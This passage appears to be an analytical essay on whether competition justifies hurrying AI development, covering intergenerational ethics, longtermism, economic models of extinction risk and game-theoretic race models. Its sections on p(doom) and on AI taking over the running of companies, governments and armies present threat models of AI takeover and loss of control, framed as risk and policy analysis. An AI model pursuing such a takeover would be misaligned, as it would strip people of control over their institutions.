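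Rawls had trouble explaining why his imagined choosers would save anything for later generations. They all belong to one generation, and nothing they decide can change whether their ancestors saved. At first he assumed they care about their children and grandchildren. He later had them choose the rule they would want every earlier generation to have followed.

Rawls's just savings principle puts institutions ahead of wealth. A slowdown that only postponed some growth would not break a duty to the people of 2226, but letting a small group use AI to abolish elections would, even if everyone became richer. However, a government that expects a rival to destroy free institutions could also appeal to just savings as a reason to race. The principle gives little guidance about extinction, because it concerns how generations should share resources and so assumes that later generations exist.

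### Why each generation passes costs on

Governments may accept a duty to later people and still fail to act on it. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, offers an explanation in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011). He describes a line of generations that never overlap, each of which can do something that benefits it immediately and harms only its successors. Every generation except the first would be better off if all of them abstained, because it would escape the harm from its predecessors. But by the time a generation can choose, its predecessors have already acted, so by abstaining it would give up its own benefit and help only those who come later. It therefore goes ahead, and each of its successors has the same reason to do so.

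Rival states can punish each other or sign a treaty, but people born in 2150 cannot retaliate against people alive in 2026 or bargain with them. Gardiner also warns that leaving problems to later generations can create real emergencies. A generation that inherits a damaged climate may have to burn more fuel to protect itself, and may have a good excuse for doing so, which means that one generation's delay can cause the next to delay too. He adds that people who benefit from delay find it easy to believe arguments for it, a tendency he calls moral corruption.

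The model fits nuclear waste and carbon dioxide better than it fits frontier AI. Real generations overlap, and many people who fear AI expect any disaster to come within their own lifetimes, which gives them selfish reasons to be careful. The model fits slower harms from AI better, such as a gradual surrender of public decisions to systems that nobody can later remove. Gardiner's account gives a reason to demand better evidence for claims of necessity, because the people making them would not bear most of a long-lasting harm if they were wrong about it. It doesn't show that any particular claim is false, since a rival may be about to build the technology.

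### The case for longtermism

Longtermists hold that effects on the long-run future are a central consideration in what people should do now. Greaves and MacAskill defend the stronger claim that effects on the far future, meaning everything after roughly a century, are the most important feature of our actions today.

They start with the best charity they can find for people alive now. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Then they estimate what the same money could do against an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction. They put the chance of one this century at 0.1%, which they regard as very cautious, and assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. That lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. The result depends on how many people the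 future would otherwise contain:

| People who would otherwise live | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10^24 (their main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10^18 (their low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10^14 (people stay on Earth, with no digital minds) | 100 |
| 2 × 10^10 (two centuries at 10 billion lives each) | 0.02 |

The last row, which is not from Greaves and MacAskill, applies their method to a two-century horizon. Over that period, AI safety does slightly worse than bednets, because its huge advantage in the other rows comes almost entirely from people born after 2226. However, Greaves and MacAskill also cite a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 5%. At that level, with the same 1% success rate, $100 would save about one life even within two centuries, 40 times as many as bednets. Over this horizon, the comparison depends more on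 the estimated risk than on how many people will live in the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument requires pure time preference to be zero or extremely close to it, which only 38% of the economists in one survey of discounting experts accepted. They acknowledge that the argument may also depend on how one treats tiny probabilities of enormous gains, and they defend it against the objection that nobody can foresee such distant effects.

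### Objections to longtermism

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad accepts almost all of these moral assumptions but disputes the arithmetic. If every century of human life is equally valuable and the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries of life. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of life, however high the constant risk is, because those who survive this century still face the same risk in every later one.

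The people most alarmed about extinction therefore have the least reason to call its prevention astronomically valuable, unless they expect the danger to pass. If the risk fell from 20% this century to 0.1% per century afterwards, the same cut would be worth 20 centuries of life, 200 times as much. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a fall. For AI, it would depend on whether people could make the technology permanently safe once they had got through its introduction. If every new generation of systems brought similar dangers, a decade of caution would be worth much less.

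An online forum reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that even a constant risk might be far lower than the usual estimates. When it is unclear whether the risk is high or low, the low possibility accounts for most of the expected length of the future, much as the lowest possible discount rate dominates Weitzman's average.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Emma Curran objects to adding up benefits across people. She starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individual complaints one at a time, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Curran imagines 100 million people who each face a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, and one man, Arthur, who already has it. The same money can either remove the group's risk or cure Arthur. Treating the group would save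 5,000 lives on average, but nobody in it has a complaint nearly as strong as Arthur's.

One might answer that 5,000 real people will die if the group goes untreated. Curran points out that no deaths are certain in catastrophes such as asteroid strikes or runaway AI, where either everyone dies or nobody does. She also admits that her reasoning seems to forbid a government from protecting a city of ten million against a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of destroying it, if the money could save one patient elsewhere. She responds by judging whole programmes of disaster prevention, since a government that protects against many volcanoes can expect to save someone.

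Her objection is strongest when each person's risk changes very little. If pacing lowered everyone's risk of death by a full percentage point, each person's complaint would be 200 times as strong as in her example. Patients who die waiting for a treatment that faster AI would have produced would also have serious complaints, and a contractualist could not dismiss those complaints merely because fewer people have them.

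### What a democracy can pay for

In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think that democratic governments, at least, cannot base their catastrophe policy on it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that if the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice now would be worthwhile for a tiny reduction in the risk of that loss. A government that acted on this premise would raise taxes on consumption, cut pensions and medical care, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would then remove that government. The premise is therefore a poor basis for policy in a democracy, though it could still be true.

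They reach a demanding conclusion without it. They propose a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and put its cost at less than $400 billion. Their calculation for the United States goes as follows:

1. The programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
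3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounted at 7% for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80% of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so most of it counts even if we give no weight to people not yet born. The discount rate hardly matters because the horizon is only ten years.

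Shulman and Thornley's weakest number is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which they defend as a low bar but do not derive. With their other figures unchanged, the programme's benefits still exceed its cost at any reduction above 0.062 points. Their case for the AI part alone is much stronger, because they expect it to cost up to $10 billion, which is worth spending if it lowers the risk by one in 65,000.

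By the same method, a slowdown that cut the risk of catastrophe within a decade by one percentage point would be worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans alone. A lead over China would have to be worth more than that to justify refusing to slow down. However, because the method counts deaths, it would give little weight to an AI dictatorship that killed few people but lasted for centuries. Shulman and Thornley allow some spending on the distant future if citizens want it, such as on refuges where survivors could rebuild. At $5 a year per American, this would come to $1.65 billion a year.

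### Necessity as a moral claim

Everyone who uses the necessity claim implies that competition excuses a risk that would otherwise be wrong to impose. The best-known account of when necessity can excuse wrongdoing is by Michael Walzer, an American political theorist. His *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) deals with soldiers who must choose between breaking the rules of war and losing. Walzer argues that the rules hold until a supreme emergency, when a community may override them to survive. He rejects the idea that a just cause loosens them gradually. The danger must be both imminent and extreme, such as the enslavement or destruction of a people. Even then, the victims keep their rights, and the leaders who override those rights bear the guilt.

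Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. He hesitantly accepts it for the period when Britain stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and had no other effective weapon. But Britain's leaders continued the bombing long after the emergency had passed, and most of its civilian victims died in those later years.

Philosophers have raised several objections to Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether an enemy could use the same excuse. If Washington and Beijing may each impose a grave risk on the world because each fears the other, the doctrine would permit the race that endangers both. Walzer's focus on the community also seems to let a small nation save itself by causing far more deaths elsewhere. He forbids measures that would bring about an even worse disaster, such as the destruction of humanity,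 but leaders in an emergency are badly placed to judge whether a measure would do so.

Michael Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) that if supreme emergencies exist, any justifiable war must be one. His argument matters for AI because any harm the race caused to bystanders would be an unintended side effect, and Walzer's rule against deliberately attacking civilians does not cover side effects in the same way. If foreseeable deaths also need an emergency to excuse them, AI developers must meet that test even if they intend no harm.

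A commercial race fails that test. A company that comes second may lose its investors or close, but its customers, its employees and the political community around it survive. A strategic race could meet the extremity condition if the winner were likely to subjugate the loser. Imminence is harder to establish. For pre-emptive war, Walzer requires a "sufficient threat", which includes a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. A rival's research programme is evidence of preparation, but not by itself of an intent to injure. A forecast that the rival might gain a decisive lead in a year or two leaves time to negotiate, strengthen defences and check the forecast.

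An emergency must also be temporary. Britain's ended when powerful allies joined the war, but in an AI race each new model gives both sides another reason to hurry. A government could meet the conditions if it had solid evidence that a rival would use an AI system to disable its defences within weeks. It could then claim an emergency to justify whatever stopped that attack, provided the remedy did not risk something worse. That would not excuse years of careless development beforehand, especially if the carelessness had helped cause the crisis.

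## Economic models of AI: how much extinction risk growth could justify

The comparison between going ahead and waiting left out the benefits that everyone forgoes during a delay, which could be large. Some economists think AI could raise economic growth from about 2% a year to 10% or even 30%, and it might also lengthen people's lives. Since 2024, economists and one philosopher have built models that weigh such gains against a chance of extinction. None of the five models below includes a rival, so they can show how much risk the gains would justify, but not whether competition leaves any choice.

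### Growing rich at a constant risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, set up the simplest trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). A planner can run AI for as long as she likes. While it runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. When she switches it off, the growth and the risk both stop permanently.

If g is the growth rate and h the hazard rate, then after T years people consume e^(gT) times as much as today, and humanity has survived with probability e^(−hT). The planner chooses T to maximise the product of that probability and each survivor's welfare u(c), with extinction counted as zero. She should stop when:

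u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / h

Here u′(c) is the welfare from one more dollar, so the left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right-hand side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of conference slides, puts the current value of a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what a person consumes. The planner therefore runs AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How soon that happens depends on η, which measures how fast extra income loses value:

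| η | Years of AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Accumulated risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13 | 3.8 times | 13% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. But when η is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and in this model people today are at six-sevenths of it, so even immediate, unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 14%.

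Relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, a result Jones (2025) called surprising when looking back on this work in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* This is because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. If AI doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, a planner who valued all years equally would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate extinction, whatever the value of η.

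The weak point is η. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, infers it from studies of how much more people pay for safety as they get richer. A 1% rise in income raises the value they put on their lives by 0.5% to 1%, which implies an η between about 0.3 and 0.8. But if η is below 0.9 in Jones's model, the value of a year of life never reaches ten times consumption. The planner then never switches AI off, because the survivors' welfare grows faster than their chance of surviving shrinks, and extinction eventually becomes certain. Few people would accept that as advice. The studies cover ordinary incomes and small risks of death, so they probably don't show what money would be worth to people 50 times richer.

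### What safety spending is worth

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

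In the model, everyone faces a single extinction risk ten years from now and can spend part of their income on reducing it until then. Three numbers determine the best ratio of safety spending to consumption:

safety spending / consumption = (percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life, in years of consumption)

With deliberately low guesses for the first two, this is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. The full calculation starts from a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Here are the results, as a share of GDP for every year of the decade:

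| Case | Best spending |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Baseline, also counting one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP when he ignored future generations and 18.4% when he included one. It was zero in a third of the runs that ignored future generations and in 15% of those that included one.

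These percentages are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 figure. Removing the whole 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years, yet in the baseline people spend 15.8% a year to remove only a third of it. The equations seem to weigh the value of a whole remaining life against one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years. If we count the cost in all ten years, the best level of spending is zero in the baseline and about 5% of GDP a year when a future generation also counts.

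This doesn't show that safety spending is a waste, because the baseline rests on a very pessimistic assumption that spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower it by 0.1 points for less than 1.5% of a year's American output, making each dollar more than 20 times as effective. Neither figure has much evidence behind it, and the case for large spending depends on which is closer to the truth.

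Lashkari also objects that Covid deaths and the cost of preventing them were easy to identify, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what a safety budget would buy. He questions the survey of AI researchers from which many people take their risk estimates, quoting critics who say that its questions assume an existential-risk perspective. Jones's paper partly addresses these points by acknowledging that the Covid analogy has many limitations and by running simulations that allow for a risk close to zero and for spending that achieves nothing.

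The spending model does not address another of Lashkari's doubts, whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also slow the technology down. Total AI investment was about 1% of American GDP when he spoke, so a safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been many times larger. A government that wanted to put in that much effort would have to slow AI itself. The loss would mainly be in economic growth, which the model does not count as a cost of safety.

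### Explosive growth and the ceiling on welfare

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, the economists Jakub Growiec of Warsaw and Klaus Prettner of Vienna (2026) link growth to extinction risk. They argue that slow human decisions hold the economy back, so growth will stay near its historical 1.75% as long as people remain in charge. Growth of 20% to 30% would require AI to take over the running of companies, governments and armies, after which nobody could correct it.

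"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. Growiec and Prettner build it from four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that goals which were good at first go wrong later and resist correction (p₄). Then:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

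If all four are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. Nobody has asked experts for the four numbers separately, so the paper offers them only as illustrations. Its main calculation runs the other way and finds the highest risk that a planner should accept. Let W₀ be total welfare with people in charge and W₁ total welfare after a takeover that goes well. If a bad takeover kills everyone at once, the planner should accept a risk of up to 1 − W₀/W₁. The paper also considers a takeover that is certain to end in extinction, but only after some years of rapid growth. With growth of 30% a year:

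| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, pure time preference 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| The same, pure time preference 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |
| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, pure time preference 3% | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| The same, pure time preference 0.2% | 267 years | 3,567 years | 6,551 years |

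In the first column, a patient planner with logarithmic utility accepts a much larger gamble than an impatient one, because most of the reward for surviving lies far in the future. But if extinction is certain, she requires that it come much later. Caring about the far future therefore doesn't necessarily make someone more cautious about AI, at least if she believes that growth will keep adding to welfare forever.

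With no discounting, a future that never ends has infinite value, so the planner rejects any path on which extinction is certain at some date. But she cannot rank gambles on survival, because a 1% chance of an infinitely valuable future and a 99% chance are both infinitely valuable. To choose between them, she would need a different rule, such as comparing the chances of survival first.

Growiec and Prettner regard η above 1 as realistic and conclude that the planner should avoid this kind of AI unless it is almost completely safe. The tiny percentages depend heavily on the assumption that people start out consuming roughly 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. At η of 1.5, people that far above the minimum already have more than 99% of the maximum possible welfare, so growth can add very little. If they consumed only 100 times the minimum, the acceptable risk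 would be about 6% instead of 0.28%. With the original starting point and an η of 1.25, which Freeman and Groom recommend for British public spending, the acceptable risk would be about 4%.

The paper also estimates how much consumption a planner would give up for safety. Even with η at 1, she would give up 87.5% of it every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. She would accept this because consumption is growing by 30% a year, which would return her to her starting level within seven years. The estimate therefore applies to people who will soon be far richer, and it is of little use for setting a safety budget for 2026. Growiec and Prettner also acknowledge that the single number η has to represent both people's dislike of risk and their willingness to wait for higher consumption, which may differ.

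### Why fear of extinction can breed impatience

One might expect people who learn of a danger to do more about it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the opposite can happen. Let m be a person's own risk of dying in a given year and M the risk that humanity goes extinct. Someone who cares only about herself will weight next year's consumption by her chance of living to enjoy it:

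(1 − m) × (1 − M)

Now suppose that she cares about her descendants as much as about herself, and that births exactly replace deaths. Her own death no longer affects the calculation, because someone she cares about will consume in her place. The weight becomes 1 − M. Extinction still matters because it would kill her descendants too.

The paper contains no calibration, but an example shows the size of the effect. If M rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the weight she gives to a benefit 100 years away falls from 90% to 37%. She then has less reason to plant a forest, store nuclear waste carefully or negotiate a treaty whose benefits will come slowly. On this reasoning, the incentive to prevent extinction weakens as the danger grows.

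Growiec and Prettner make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, and this covers most of what people mean by prevention. The paradox arises when people treat the risk of extinction as fixed. An analyst who does this while judging a plan to reduce the risk makes the mistake described in the section on discounting. In Jones's spending model, the danger comes once and money can reduce it, so doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending. In the paradox model, the danger returns every year whatever anyone does.

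So the paper is better read as a prediction about fatalism than as a reason to do less. It would apply to an official who thinks nothing can stop a dangerous AI race and so sees little point in starting on slow remedies. The paper reports no surveys or experiments, which would be needed to show whether people actually become less patient when they hear about extinction.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

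The philosopher Nick Bostrom became known for arguing that the loss of future generations would make extinction uniquely terrible. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead takes a person-affecting view and asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

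The first calculation needs only two life expectancies. The average person alive now has about 40 years left, since people live to about 73 and half the world is over 30 or so. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. One divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when:

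(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

This is a choice between now and never, and Bostrom next allows people to wait. Safety researchers reduce the risk by a constant fraction each year, while 2.5% of the living die each year before the launch. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is:

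t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. Here is what it gives for different assumptions:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
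| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research achieves little, people gain little by waiting for it, so launching immediately can be justified even at a 50% risk of extinction. When waiting is worthwhile, the risk remaining at launch does not depend on the initial risk. If the risk falls 10% a year, people who care only about those now alive should launch once it reaches about 19%. If it falls 50% a year, they should wait until it reaches about 3%.

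Bostrom then adds complications. Discounting later years by 3% lengthens the wait, as does assuming that a person's thousandth year is worth less than the fiftieth. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. The most important change is that the productivity of safety work varies over time. Researchers can learn only so much from weaker systems, and he expects them to make rapid progress once they can test the real one, until they run out of easy problems. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, the pause should end early when the system passes and continue when it fails.

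A late pause is hard to carry out in a race. A developer that is ahead can use its lead for safety work only until the next competitor catches up, and Bostrom notes that current leads are a few months. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. He also warns that a pause could backfire by moving work to less cautious countries or into military programmes, and that hardware accumulated during the pause could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. For these reasons, he says the calculations do not by themselves support any policy.

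The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds that unconvincing. He calls the restriction to existing people in Bostrom's paper "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while publishing the argument for it. He also argues that people care about more than their own wellbeing, and suspects that most would reject outright a gamble on thousand-year lives that might kill everyone. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss.

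Commenters on the online forum where Bostrom posted the paper made similar complaints. Some said that many living people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, but the model gives no weight to the second wish. Others pointed out that a bad outcome could be worse than death. One noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the 97% rule would justify killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years.

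A weaker objection was that his assumed lifespan of 1,400 years was arbitrary and that a longer one would favour launching at once. In the case with a 50% risk that falls 10% a year, a lifespan of a million years shortens the best wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years, because once the gain is large enough, the best wait depends almost entirely on the chance of living to receive it.

Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more complicated ethics. He thinks it useful to work out what each part implies separately, and he had done this for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He had meant to cover both views this time but left out the impersonal analysis because the text was already long. He also said that governments usually care about an even narrower group, their own citizens.

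That is a fair defence of the method, and the paper states the restriction in its abstract, but the result depends on that restriction. Suppose a planner counts every year that anyone lives over the next two centuries, and the population stays at 8 billion. People would live 1.6 trillion years in total with or without superintelligence, because the long-lived take the places of people who would otherwise have been born. The acceptable risk then falls from 97% to zero, or to 50% if superintelligence makes each year twice as good.

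One commenter suggested a much smaller concession, in which people might give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, they would wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

### Which assumption matters most

Bostrom's is the only one of the five models in which the planner can postpone AI until it is safer, and he assumes the rate of safety progress, since nobody has measured it. The table shows the assumption that moves each model's answer most:

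| Model | Assumption | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | Shape of utility | Accepted risk falls from 33% to 4% when η rises from 1 to 2 |
| Jones on safety spending | Whether spending lowers the risk | Best spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to nothing if money is a fifth as effective |
| Growiec and Prettner on p(doom) | Shape of utility | Accepted risk falls from 45% to 0.28% when η rises from 1 to 1.5 |
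| Growiec and Prettner on the paradox | Whether prevention lowers the risk | A greater danger weakens the incentive to act if people think the risk is fixed, and can strengthen it if they think they can reduce it |
| Bostrom on timing | Weight on unborn people | Accepted risk falls from 97% to zero if all years lived in the next two centuries count equally |

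## Game theory: when competition leaves no choice

Game theorists represent a contest between two rivals as a table of moves and payoffs. The order of the four payoffs determines whether competition leaves the rivals a choice.

### When haste is always the best reply

Suppose countries A and B can each hold back, developing AI no faster than safety work can follow, or hurry. Each cell gives A's payoff first, in arbitrary units:

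| | B holds back | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A hurries | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets nothing by holding back and 1 by hurrying. Hurrying is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the purest form of the necessity claim, since a country that holds back alone only hurts itself. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its commitment to pause.

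Now suppose that a hurried system is more likely to go badly wrong, so that hurrying alone pays only 2:

| | B holds back | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A hurries | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B hurries, A should still hurry, but if B holds back, A now does better to hold back too. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual haste are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from hurrying, so A should hold back if p is at least 50%.

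Industry leaders talk as if they were in an assurance game. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. These answers are weak evidence that the leaders are in an assurance game, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same. That player also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, and gains even more if its rival believes the answer and stops while it keeps racing.

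### Playing the game again

Governments and companies revise their AI policies all the time, so a rival can punish haste later. Suppose both countries hold back until one of them hurries, after which both hurry forever. Let w be the weight that each gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Holding back is then worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − w). Hurrying brings 5 once and 1 in every later round. Holding back is at least as good when:

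3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w), or w ≥ 0.5

With yearly rounds, a discount rate of 2% gives a w of 0.98, and even 7% gives 0.93. Impatience alone therefore doesn't destroy cooperation.

A government has reason to hurry if it believes the contest is about to end for good. The next round's payoff matters only if there is a next round, so each country must multiply w by the probability that there will be one. A government that sees a 60% chance of this year settling the contest has a w of 0.39 and will hurry. If both sides know which round is the last, cooperation fails from the start. Neither can be punished for hurrying in the last round, so both will hurry then. Restraint in the round before therefore can't secure cooperation in the last, so both will hurry in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A government may care a great deal about people in 2226 and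 still hurry because it expects its rival to win permanently by 2028.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race concerns how much safety developers give up, not whether they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

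Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is 3, skill can put a team up to three points ahead, while dropping every precaution gains it only one point.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. With µ at 3, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

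| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team that cuts its precautions improves its chance of winning, but the extra risk leaves it worse off only in the cases where it would have won anyway. With five equal teams, that is one case in five, compared with one in two when there are two teams, so each team has less reason to be careful. More teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

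Knowledge of rivals' progress increases the danger in every row of the table. When all capabilities are public, the best team only has to stay ahead of the second best. At full enmity its safety level equals the gap between them, so a leader with a gap of 0.2 accepts an 80% risk of disaster. (At low µ and low enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is always safest.)

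Teams in this model choose once, and the first AI ends the contest, so there is no later round in which they could respond to what they learn about each other. This limitation matters for verification. The model also caps enmity at the point where a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. More recent models allow a disaster to be many times worse than losing.

### Reasons to race that are also reasons to stop

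Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A careful country beats a hasty one with probability x, which is below one half. If either country hurries, both bear an expected cost c from a possible catastrophe. Hurrying alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

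(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

When c is larger, it is an assurance game. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a careful country beats a hurrying one 20% of the time. Hurrying against a careful rival then gains 2.4, so mutual restraint is stable if c is above 2.4. If the careful country would still win 45% of the time, the gain is only 0.4. The necessity claim therefore requires both that second place be terrible and that haste make a large difference to who comes first.

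In a repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries benefit from weaker AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, they can sustain restraint as long as they benefit more in the meantime when both develop AI carefully than when both rush. That condition is plausible if rushing causes accidents, but the model doesn't establish it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that accumulating existential risk can create conditions for cooperation.

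A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how large the risk must be to deter building. Let W be the value of winning, D the loss from a catastrophe, and k the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds, everyone gets zero. Building alone is worth (1 − k)W − kD, which is negative when k is above W / (W + D). The commentator Hunter Ash had argued that deterrence fails unless the risk is well above 50%. That holds if D equals W, but if D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%.

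The loss from coming second doesn't affect that threshold, but it does affect how much trust each side needs. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back once it is 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it must be 71% sure. A greater loss from coming second therefore makes restraint more fragile, but it doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

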